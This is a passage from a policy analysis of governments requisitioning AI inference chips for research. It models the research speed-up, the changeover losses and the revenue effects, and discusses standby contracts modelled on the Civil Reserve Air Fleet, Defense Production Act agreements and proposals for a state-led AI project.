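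Requested funds also can't be spent until Congress appropriates them. The stopgap law funds agencies at fiscal 2026 levels through December 11 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). It was meant to give Congress time to agree on a full spending package for fiscal 2027, according to Heckman (2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*). To take the million accelerators in December, the government would probably need an emergency appropriation.

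If the government took the machines without paying, the owners could sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and a standing appropriation called the Judgment Fund would normally pay any award. They might wait years. International Paper lost its water in 1918 and won its case in 1931. The Army returned Kimball Laundry's plant in 1946, but the company only won the right to claim for lost customers in 1949. Courts add interest, but a developer with large debts could fail before the money arrived. Congress could reduce that risk by funding monthly payments from the start, which might also make companies less reluctant to build new data centers.

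### Which users lose service first

If a company could choose whom to cut off, it would probably start with free users, who bring in the least revenue. Most of the more than one billion people who use AI pay nothing for it, so this first cut could affect a very large number of people. Some would lose little more than entertainment, but others might rely on the service to translate official letters or understand a diagnosis and be unable to afford a subscription.

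The price a customer pays is a poor guide to the harm of losing service. Dodge cites federal auditors' warning that prioritizing defense orders could leave a maker of lifesaving medical equipment without semiconductors it already struggled to get. The AI equivalent might be a small firm that uses inference to handle emergency calls and pays less for it than an advertising agency does.

An allocation order could rank uses instead. Officials would estimate the harm of cutting each one and the number of accelerators the cut would free. In the earlier handover example, the chatbot kept 40,000 of the 95,000 accelerators it needs at its busiest hour. The split below is invented, since developers do not publish one in this form:

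| Use | Accelerators before | Accelerators after |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services, hospitals and utilities | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Banking, cybersecurity and other services many people depend on | 17,000 | 15,000 |
| Other paying customers | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Free text service | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Image and video generation | 5,000 | 0 |

The 2,000 accelerators for free users might run a smaller model with short answers, which would preserve the most basic uses. A ranking like this would also be consistent with the Commerce Department's policy against retail rationing, because it limits classes of use rather than individuals.

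In the Niagara requisition, the secretary of war gave the power company a schedule of customers and amounts, and the company distributed the electricity. An order requisitioning inference capacity could give an AI developer a similar schedule to follow.

The gold mine order had some features worth copying. It exempted small mines, allowed enough work to keep closed ones safe, and let owners appeal by letter if they faced exceptional hardship. An AI order could exempt firms that use very little computing, because cutting them off would free few machines and generate many appeals. It could also keep accounts and stored files accessible, so that customers who lost access to the model could still retrieve their work.

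The gold mines had seven days to stop new development and up to 60 days to cease operations. A cyberattack might allow only a few hours' notice, but for a six-month research project, officials could give customers several weeks to find another supplier. Before cutting anyone off, officials should also check that the freed machines would be useful. The gold mines were closed in 1942 partly to move miners into copper mining, but fewer moved than officials had hoped.

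## How much faster research would go

Redirecting inference chips to research speeds up AI research by less than it increases research compute. In the worked example, a leading developer gets 63% more research compute, which would probably make its research about a quarter faster. Over a six-month requisition, that would add a little under a month and a half of progress. A badly managed changeover could cancel most of that gain, and slower investment afterward could reverse it.

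### From chips to speed

The simplest model of the research speed-up, *s*, is

*s* = *m*^β

where *m* is the compute multiplier and β measures how strongly progress responds to computing. If β is 1, doubling research compute doubles the speed of research. If β is 0, extra chips do nothing. In between, a 1% increase in research compute raises the speed by about β percent.

β is probably below 1 because researchers try their most promising experiments first, so extra chips go to weaker ideas. Teams working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work, and people still need time to interpret results and decide what to try next.

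With β = 0.5, the speed-up *s* is the square root of the multiplier *m*. In the worked example, *m* is 1.63, so *s* is 1.28. For the project that pools four developers, *m* is 6.5, so *s* is 2.55.

The gain can also be expressed as time saved. A developer's research compute grows even without a requisition, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that it roughly triples each year. At that rate, growing by a factor of *m* takes

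ln(*m*) / ln(3) years

For *m* = 1.63, the requisition gives the developer the computing it would otherwise have had 0.44 years, or about 5 months, later. For *m* = 6.5, the head start is 1.7 years. The gain in research progress is smaller than the head start in computing.

The table applies the formula to several multipliers from the earlier estimates.

| Case | *m* | *s* if β = 1/3 | *s* if β = 1/2 | *s* if β = 2/3 | Equivalent growth in research compute |
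|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1 month |
| Anthropic's split in 2025 | 1.28 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 3 months |
| Worked example | 1.63 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 5 months |
| High case | 2.53 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 10 months |
| Four developers pooled | 6.5 | 1.87 | 2.55 | 3.48 | 20 months |

The advantage shrinks if the state takes a fixed number of chips while the developer's own fleet keeps growing. In the worked example, the redirected chips add the equivalent of 252,000 research chips to a research fleet of 400,000. A year later that fleet would have tripled to 1.2 million, and the same 252,000 chips would raise research compute by 21% and research speed by 10%. To keep *s* at 1.28, the state would also have to take the same share of new serving capacity.

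The pooled project's speed-up of 2.55 needs more caution because it compares the project with one developer working alone, and the other three were also doing research before the takeover. If the four had mostly been solving the same problems in secret, pooling would end that duplication and the national speed-up might be close to 2.55. If they had already been learning from each other through publications, products and staff who changed jobs, the better comparison is with their combined research compute, which rises by only 63%. The national speed-up would then be close to 1.28.

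A small public laboratory that went from 10,000 accelerators to 110,000 would have an *m* of 11 and an *s* of 3.3. But *s* multiplies the laboratory's own rate of progress, which may be slow, so the laboratory could still be behind the leading developers after speeding up.

### How strongly research responds to computing

Nobody has measured β directly, but one way to estimate it is to look at how developers spend their money. A company that chooses its inputs well buys chips until another dollar spent on chips adds as much research as another dollar spent on staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company does this, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more of that input.

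By one estimate, researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If computing made up the other two-thirds, 10% more computing would add about 6.7% more research effort. Duplicated work would reduce the effect on progress further. With no duplication, β would be 0.67. With a duplication factor of 0.75 it would be 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.5, and with a factor of 0.5 it would be 0.33. The table uses these three values. The duplication factor is largely a guess, and companies growing this quickly may not be dividing their money between salaries and computing in the best proportions.

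Spending shares are also reliable only for small changes. A large requisition changes the balance between chips and researchers, so its effect depends on how easily one can replace the other, which is the main dispute about compute and research speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. If progress depends on experiments that need a lot of computing, more researchers will not help past some point, however capable they are.

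Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with 27 annual observations of individual companies from 2014 to 2024, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu used how much the companies increased computing per employee in response to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. If σ is above 1, the two can replace each other fairly easily. If it is below 1, research requires both, and at zero they are useful only in fixed proportions.

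The first model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can readily make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models. The second model accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, which makes experiments at close to full size increasingly expensive. It gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace large experiments at all.

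The conflict between the two results persisted when Whitfill and Wu dropped recent years or included only DeepMind, for which they had the best wage data. However, the first result looks less secure than they suggest, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, across the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

The data are also weak. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training, because that was the reported ratio of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second model could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

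This dispute matters less for a requisition than for a software explosion. Better software can supply more AI researchers but not more chips for their experiments. A requisition gives the project more chips, which it can divide between experiments and AI agents that do research. Even if σ were zero, the project could increase both inputs together, as long as the agents could do the work of human staff. If they could not, extra chips would help only where researchers already had more good experiments than they could run.

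The project could also waste the advantage by training a much bigger AI model. In the second model of research, speed depends on how many near-full-size experiments the project can run. If the requisition adds 63% to its research compute, but its new main model also takes 63% more compute to train, the project can run no more of those experiments than before.

How much agents can do therefore matters for β. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. They also quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A serving fleet is already set up to run agents, so this trend makes redirected inference chips more useful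 for research than they would have been two years ago.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that added computing power will speed up research more as AI improves, because more chips will mean more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. On that view, β should rise over time. If agents could do all the research, chips would be almost the only input, and only duplication would keep β below 1. With a duplication factor of 0.75, an *m* of 1.63 would then give an *s* of 1.44.

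Research that is only partly automated benefits less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of tasks, all of which need doing. If AI can do half of them, the human staff can concentrate on the other half, but the amount they can do still limits total output. With the paper's central value for how easily one task can replace another, even unlimited AI labor would raise research capacity to no more than about six times what the human staff could achieve alone. A project that already runs many agents might be so close to such a limit that more agents would add little.

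Experiments on small models may also miss some improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that advances in training methods have cut the computing needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scales and 1.5 at small ones. This is a reason to choose a lower β when the requisitioned fleet is spread across many sites and so suits small experiments better than large ones.

### When progress would feed on itself

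The effect considered so far is a one-time increase in research speed from the requisition. The effect could be much larger if faster research produces better AI systems for doing research, which then speed it up further. Economists ask whether this cycle could continue without more chips or human staff. If it could, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, in which progress in AI software keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware.

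Suppose AI agents already do all the research. When they make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents. But good ideas become harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency needs more work than the last. Let *k* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress feeds on itself if

*k* > 1

If parallel research involves no duplication, a *k* of 1.2 means that each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes about 5.3 months and the third about 4.8. With a *k* of 0.8, progress continues but slows, because each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes about 7.1 months and the third about 8.5.

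Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published two influential analyses of this condition in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress. According to Tadepalli, they put *k* between 1 and 4. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both analyses assumed that AI had already fully automated AI research, so they concern what might happen after that point.

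They also depend on AI researchers being able to work around a shortage of chips for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when researchers and computing cannot easily replace each other, better software alone produces an intelligence explosion only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion by themselves.

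Tadepalli drops the assumption of complete automation and asks how quickly automation is spreading. This leads to two conditions, and progress on one cannot make up for failure on the other. AI must become efficient quickly enough to keep enlarging the supply of AI labor, and it must take over new tasks quickly enough that human work does not hold back overall progress.

The central estimate of *k* is 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold, and 3.45 for taking over new tasks. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

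The result also depends on how one measures past research effort. Tadepalli divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of AI companies' staff, 0.86. Cunningham and colleagues count computing as well as staff, and assume that the combined effort tripled every year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.10. Using their figure in Tadepalli's ratio lowers *k* to 0.84, which is below the threshold. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training stops the process.

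Cunningham and colleagues used a different test, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Even if that is accurate and the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by only about 9%, which is too little to meet the threshold. They think AI's effect on AI research is getting stronger, however.

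The 15% figure is also sensitive to its assumptions that doubling research effort has historically doubled the efficiency of algorithms, and that better algorithms raise the index as much as a proportional increase in training compute. But it has a practical advantage, since AI companies could measure how much each new model helps their researchers and publish the results.

None of these conditions includes the number of chips, so taking over a serving fleet would not turn slowing progress into a lasting explosion. It would make each step quicker without changing the relation between one step and the next. If an explosion were already under way, an *s* of 1.28 would let progress that would have taken 12 months happen in about 9.4.

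That could still matter a great deal to a government in a close race. Extra chips could also help a project automate its research sooner, and so reach the point where the feedback becomes strong. But a government that justified a requisition by predicting an explosion would need evidence that the feedback was already strong enough, and more chips would not provide that evidence.

### Six months with one month of changeover

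These speeds apply only once the redirected chips are doing useful research. Preparing them also takes up the time of engineers who would otherwise be supporting research. If a requisition lasts *T* months, the changeover takes *c* months, and research during the changeover runs at a fraction *p* of its normal speed, the gain in months of normal progress is

(*T* − *c*)*s* + *cp* − *T*

With *T* = 6, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.28, the gain is 1.4 months if the developer's existing research carries on normally during the changeover (*p* = 1), but only 0.4 months, or about 12 days, if it stops completely (*p* = 0). A project could easily lose those 12 days to a security check or a dispute over who may use the machines.

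If research stops during the changeover, a changeover longer than *T*(1 − 1/*s*) would leave the project behind where it would have been without the extra chips. For the six-month requisition, this limit is about 40 days. With a β of 1/3, it falls to about 27 days.

The pooled project has more room for error, but its changeover is harder. Suppose merging four developers' research stops their work for three months. If the project then does three months of research at 2.55 times the speed of a single developer, it completes the equivalent of 7.7 months of that developer's work. That is 1.7 months more than the developer would have done alone in the same six months.

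The safest plan is to leave the existing research fleet alone until the redirected chips are ready. This would keep *p* close to 1, and starting with research agents on the existing serving software would shorten *c*. A longer requisition would also make the changeover a smaller share of the total time, but customers would lose service for longer.

### Lost revenue, data and chip orders

A developer's customers help pay for its next chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing and data to improve the AI further. A requisition interrupts the loop by removing the customers.

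If a requisition halved Anthropic's revenue for six months, the company would lose $17 billion, based on its revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% of the lost revenue would have remained after the cost of serving customers, the company would have about $10 billion less to spend. That amount could rent more than 900,000 accelerators for six months at $2.50 an hour each, nearly as many as the one million in the earlier compensation example.

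The comparison is rough, because the company would not have spent all of that money on research, and compensation might replace some of it. AI companies also pay for much of their growth with outside investment. Investors may care less about six months of lost revenue than about whether the government will requisition capacity again. If they expect it to, they may invest less or demand a higher return, and cloud companies may order fewer chips.

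Even a modest drop in orders could cancel the gain. Suppose a developer's research compute grows 2.5-fold in the year after the requisition instead of tripling, and then returns to its usual growth rate. From then on, it has 17% less research compute than it would have had. With β = 0.5, research runs about 9% slower, which would cancel a gain of 1.4 months in about 16 months. In an emergency, a government might reasonably accept slower progress later in exchange for faster progress now, but this would be a bad trade if the aim was to stay ahead for years.

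The government can reduce this loss by paying promptly and promising a fixed end date. It can also keep buying chips during the requisition so that manufacturers do not give the developer's place in the queue to someone else.

Developers would also lose data along with their users, because they train new models on some customer conversations and learn from their models' failures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that companies publish how they divide their computing. Its example disclosure marks only a small part of customer use as feeding back into training, but the numbers are illustrative, so they are weak evidence of how much customer data matters. Six months without most users would probably do little harm to research on mathematics or code, where software can check the answers. It might do more harm to a model's ability to handle vague requests from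 ordinary people.

### Anthropic's six-week training delay

Recent estimates of how to slow AI down offer some evidence about how to speed it up. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

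The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The model assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

The estimate suggests that when one large training run starts matters much less than whether research continues. A government that requisitioned chips only to start a training run six weeks early might therefore reach new capabilities just a few days sooner, if starting early speeds progress about as much as starting late slows it.

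But the estimate is very weak evidence about β. Anthropic postponed one use of its compute and kept its research going, whereas a requisition would increase the total compute available for research by moving chips from customers. The 2 to 3 days therefore don't show that research compute hardly matters.

The same group estimates a far larger effect from moving computing. Larsen and Dean propose moving it in the opposite direction, from research that makes AI more capable to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027, down from 64% in their illustrative starting point, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cut would give an *m* of 0.23 and, with β = 0.5, an *s* of 0.48, so research would run at about half speed. It would then take about two years to fall a year behind, so the simple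 formula gives a plausible delay, although their model is much more detailed.

The example also suggests that moving chips can slow a developer much more than it can speed one up. Customers in the example use only 19% of the computing. If the state redirected 60% of that share and each redirected chip was 70% as useful for research, research compute would rise by 12% and research speed by about 6%.

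Moving computing capacity also takes effect sooner than most other ways of changing the speed of research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) found that limits on research compute slow progress immediately, while rules that make researchers wait before using new models have more of their effect in the long run.

Those waiting periods matter for managing a state project. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone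 superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Delays before researchers can use new models are about as large as the whole gain from the six-month requisition. If a classified project needed two weeks of security checks before its researchers could use each new model, it could over time lose most of what the extra chips had added. Officials would need to approve new models quickly or carry out the checks during training.

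A government might also want the redirected chips for safety research, in which case *s* would be the wrong measure of success. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive, but researchers learn more about how to make them safe. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, concentrating the extra safety work early lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much safety research can achieve, which nobody knows well. Still, on these estimates, a requisition could be justified despite the loss to customers, even if it did not make AI more capable any sooner.

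## Standby contracts, state ownership and nationalization

A government gains little from a requisition if officials spend the first month working out how to use the machines, so it has good reason to arrange capacity in advance. US airlines have promised aircraft to the military since 1951, and phone companies put emergency workers' calls ahead of everyone else's. Similar contracts could give a state much of the computing it would get from a requisition, with less delay and less legal risk. Public ownership of AI companies, which politicians on the left and right proposed in 2026, would by itself move very little computing into research.

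### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

In 1948 and 1949, American and British aircraft supplied West Berlin during a Soviet blockade. The airlift persuaded defense officials that a major emergency would require more transport aircraft than the military had, and in December 1951 the Defense and Commerce Departments created the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines pledge particular aircraft by contract, and those aircraft carry ordinary passengers and freight until the military needs them. In return, the airlines get preference for the military's peacetime business, as the Transportation Department's *Civil Reserve Airfleet Allocations* explains.

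In 2014 an airline had to commit at least 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft to join the international part of the fleet, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. By 2021 the requirement was 40% of suitable aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021). Airlines must also keep four complete crews for each aircraft. Pentagon inspectors examine an airline's planes, training and maintenance before it gets a contract, and officials review its record every six months.

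The military can activate the fleet in three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilization. Once an airline receives a mission, it has 24 to 48 hours to get the aircraft ready. The airline's staff still fly and maintain the aircraft, but the military decides where it goes.

Airlines join the fleet voluntarily, but its legal basis is the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act, which gives the government a compulsory power behind the contract.

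Officials have activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet only three times: for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, for the Iraq War in 2003, and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. The Afghan activation used 18 aircraft from six airlines, or 4% of the reserve. TWZ's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is* lists 450 aircraft pledged by 24 airlines at the time, 413 of them for international flights. The 18 airliners moved evacuees onward from temporary bases, which freed military aircraft for the dangerous flights to and from Kabul. The Defense Department expected no major effect on commercial flights.

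A reserve of this kind depends on what the companies own. In November 2026 the head of the Air Force's mobility forces warned that a shortage of new widebody airliners could weaken the fleet, as Aviation Week's *USAF* reported. AI computing capacity, by contrast, is growing for now. If a cloud company pledged 40% of its accelerators, the reserve would grow with each new data center it opened.

### Priority on phone networks

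Phone networks often become congested in a disaster because so many people call at once. The Wireless Priority Service, managed by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lets authorized emergency and security staff enter a short code that moves their calls to the front of the queue. CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)* reports that 95% of these calls get through. A companion service prioritizes landline calls. Both are free to users, according to CISA's *Resilient Together with Priority Telecommunications Services (PTS)*.

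Mobile companies choose whether to offer wireless priority, and the rules divide users into five levels. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service* notes that a separate program for installing and repairing circuits is compulsory for the companies.

Official descriptions differ on whether wireless priority calls can disrupt ordinary calls. CISA says they never cut off a call in progress. Rules from the FCC, the telecommunications regulator, allow a priority call to interrupt or degrade other voice calls, except 911 calls.

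An AI developer could offer something similar by marking the accounts of hospitals, fire services and utilities in advance. Suppose a disaster triples emergency users' demand on the chatbot from the earlier examples, from 8,000 accelerators to 24,000. Total demand at the busiest hour rises to 111,000 accelerators, but the chatbot has only 100,000. With priority, the emergency users get all 24,000 they need. That leaves 76,000 for everyone else, who need 87,000, so about one of their requests in eight has to wait. Officials do not have to enter a data center or pay rent on machines, and the service returns to normal as soon as demand falls.

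A phone call uses roughly the same capacity whoever makes it, but a single account can start thousands of AI agents. The developer would need to limit how much capacity each priority account can use, or heavy use by one agency could crowd out hospitals.

This arrangement would suit disaster relief and cyber defense very well. It would not help a national research project, because it would not move any accelerators into research.

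### Proposals for a compute reserve

The United States has assembled an emergency computing pool once before. In March 2020, government laboratories, universities and technology companies formed a consortium to lend supercomputers to coronavirus researchers. It had a working process within a week, grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. Its members had about 600 petaflops in total (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second). For the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, that equals very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 H100 chips, which is a small fleet by today's standards.

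The White House National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) drew on this experience to propose a permanent version, explicitly modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. A program office would sign agreements with providers, define what counts as an emergency, and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year, but most of the money would go on machines. The council recommended adding 20% to an agency's computing capacity. Researchers would use the addition in normal times, and in return the agency would give up a much larger share of its capacity in a crisis.

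The consortium was fast, but it had no formal agreements on intellectual property. It could therefore support only research that scientists were free to publish, which excluded much private work on treatments. Lending the machines also delayed other science. The council concluded that officials should negotiate access before a crisis, but the government does not appear to have built the reserve.

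*The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (Carroll, 2026) revived the idea, proposing to treat commercial data centers like the airliners in the reserve fleet. Carroll, a Space Force major, was mainly concerned with retraining military AI models during a war, which can take thousands of GPUs. Chips stockpiled at the Pentagon's own sites would sit idle between crises and leave fewer for commercial buyers.

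Security rules are the main obstacle. Classified work must run in dedicated, government-controlled facilities, and commercial sites may employ foreign nationals. Carroll proposes replacing physical separation with software that controls access and erases sensitive data afterward, but concedes that the software is not foolproof. A government could reduce the risk by certifying a few buildings and their staff in peacetime.

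The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a technology policy group, made a similar proposal in August. It cited the 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, when use of AI on classified systems peaked at 20 billion tokens a day. That is only about 230,000 tokens a second, which would require about 230 accelerators if each processed 1,000 tokens a second, or 2,300 if each processed 100.

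Both speeds are assumptions, since the actual speed depends heavily on the model and on how much text it reads. Still, they suggest that the Pentagon was short of machines cleared for secret work rather than machines in general. A war with China might need 100 times as many tokens, which would take 23,000 to 230,000 accelerators on the same assumptions. Even the higher number is less than 4% of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Retraining models would add to the total.

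OpenAI has asked for a reserve the government would control itself. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for chips, buildings, power and operators dedicated to public use in a letter to congressional leaders, and compared them to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The letter's best example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when the model became available.

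Oil is a poor comparison in one respect, because it can be stored for years, while accelerators become outdated within a few years and the government would have to keep replacing them. Lehane acknowledges this by asking for capacity that is "refreshable". OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, because a government with its own chips would be a customer for OpenAI's models and would have less reason to requisition OpenAI's capacity.

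### A standby agreement for 100,000 accelerators

None of these proposals specifies how many commercial accelerators a company would give up at each stage. For the cloud company with 100,000 accelerators, an agreement might look like this:

| Stage | Trigger | Accelerators | Notice | Who loses service at the busiest hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Regional disaster or a cyberattack on hospitals | 5,000 | 24 hours | Nobody |
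| II | Major war | 20,000 | 48 hours | Image and video generation, and a third of the free text service |
| III | National mobilization | 40,000 | One week | Image and video generation, and the whole free text service |

The last column uses the invented split from the earlier example, in which free text takes 30,000 accelerators and images and video take 5,000. On that split, even Stage III leaves every paying customer connected.

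The contract would name the buildings and the hourly price, and set an end date for each activation. It would also settle which uses of a model the developer accepts, so that the two sides would not repeat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic during an emergency. Both the cloud company and the developer renting its machines would have to sign. Once a year, engineers would move a few thousand accelerators to government work and back.

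Much of the cost would come from keeping capacity easy to free. The cloud company could offer customers a 10% discount for accepting interruptions, with the government paying the difference. At $2.50 an hour, the discount on 40,000 accelerators would cost

40,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.25 = $87.6 million a year

Renting the same machines all year and leaving them idle would cost ten times as much. The government would still pay the full hourly price during an activation.

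For research, the agreement mainly saves time. In the earlier example of a six-month requisition, a one-month changeover that stopped existing research left a gain of only 0.4 months of progress. If practice cut the changeover to a week, the gain would be 1.4 months, even with research stopped for that week. The state could also choose buildings that suit research. Redirecting 40% of the worked example's serving fleet, at 90% usefulness, gives an *m* of 1.54 and, with β = 0.5, an *s* of 1.24. That is close to the 1.28 from redirecting 60% of a less suitable fleet.

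Persuading AI companies to sign standby contracts may be harder than persuading airlines. Some charter airlines depend on military flights, but the leading AI companies earn most of their revenue from private customers, so preferential access to government business is worth less to them. The government could also offer a standby fee or faster permits for new data centers. It would need several companies to join at once, because a company that gave up 40,000 accelerators while its rivals kept all of theirs might permanently lose its free users.

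### Voluntary agreements between competitors

Rival companies that plan together how to divide capacity and customers normally risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way around this by letting the president, or an official acting for him, bring competitors together to draft a voluntary agreement on national defense or emergency preparedness. The official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to either. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

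Joining an approved agreement is voluntary. Companies that follow one have a defense against antitrust suits, and against customers' breach-of-contract suits if emergency action under the agreement was the predominant cause of the breach. An agreement lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it.

The Maritime Administration uses such an agreement to line up commercial cargo ships for the military in stages, much like the air fleet. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used another to coordinate companies that made and distributed medical supplies during the pandemic.

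AI developers could agree that if one of them gave up its serving fleet for research, the others would serve its hospitals and other essential customers. They could also agree on common software for running research jobs, which would address one of the main difficulties in combining their fleets. Section 708 is exempt from the Act's expiry on December 11, so officials could start work on these agreements even if Congress let Title I lapse. But they could not force a reluctant company to carry out an agreement, so a planner would also want a contract or a rated order.

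### Threats in place of orders

A government can also use its emergency powers without issuing an order. The reported Pentagon talks in November 2026 about using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board are a disputed example. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after a personal scandal, and the board insisted it was not considering his return. He returned 11 days later. The *Washington Post*'s account of the talks relied on three people familiar with the matter and also named Hegseth's deputy, Steve Feinberg.

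According to Cook, the Pentagon specifically denied that Hegseth, Feinberg or Undersecretary Emil Michael had proposed using the Act this way. President Trump separately said he had "convinced" the board to bring Huang back. Even if officials discussed the Act, there is no public evidence that the threat reached the board or changed its mind.

The Act does not let a president choose a company's executives, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* pointed out. The reported leverage was indirect, since rated orders could make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work. A court might well reject orders whose real purpose was to change the company's management, but a board that expected years of litigation might give in first.

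The government could obtain computing capacity the same way. An official might tell a cloud company that the government would prefer a voluntary offer of 20,000 accelerators to a rated order for 60,000. The company could agree the same afternoon, and no judge would review the arrangement because there would be no order to challenge. The company would risk liability, though, because the Act's liability shield does not cover machines it volunteers.

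Repeated threats also become less credible. Anthropic did not give in to the Pentagon's ultimatum in February, and other companies could see that no order followed. Frequent threats might also turn Congress against the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, already criticizes the Act as a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. A planner who expects to need Title I in a real emergency therefore has reason not to weaken its credibility by threatening to use it in a dispute with a company.

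### Proposals for a government-led project

Some proposals would go beyond borrowing capacity and put the state in charge of developing advanced AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would run some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to be decisive in war. He thought that a start-up could not protect it from foreign spies and that private executives should not command it. The companies might take part as contractors or through joint ventures, so the government would not have to own them outright.

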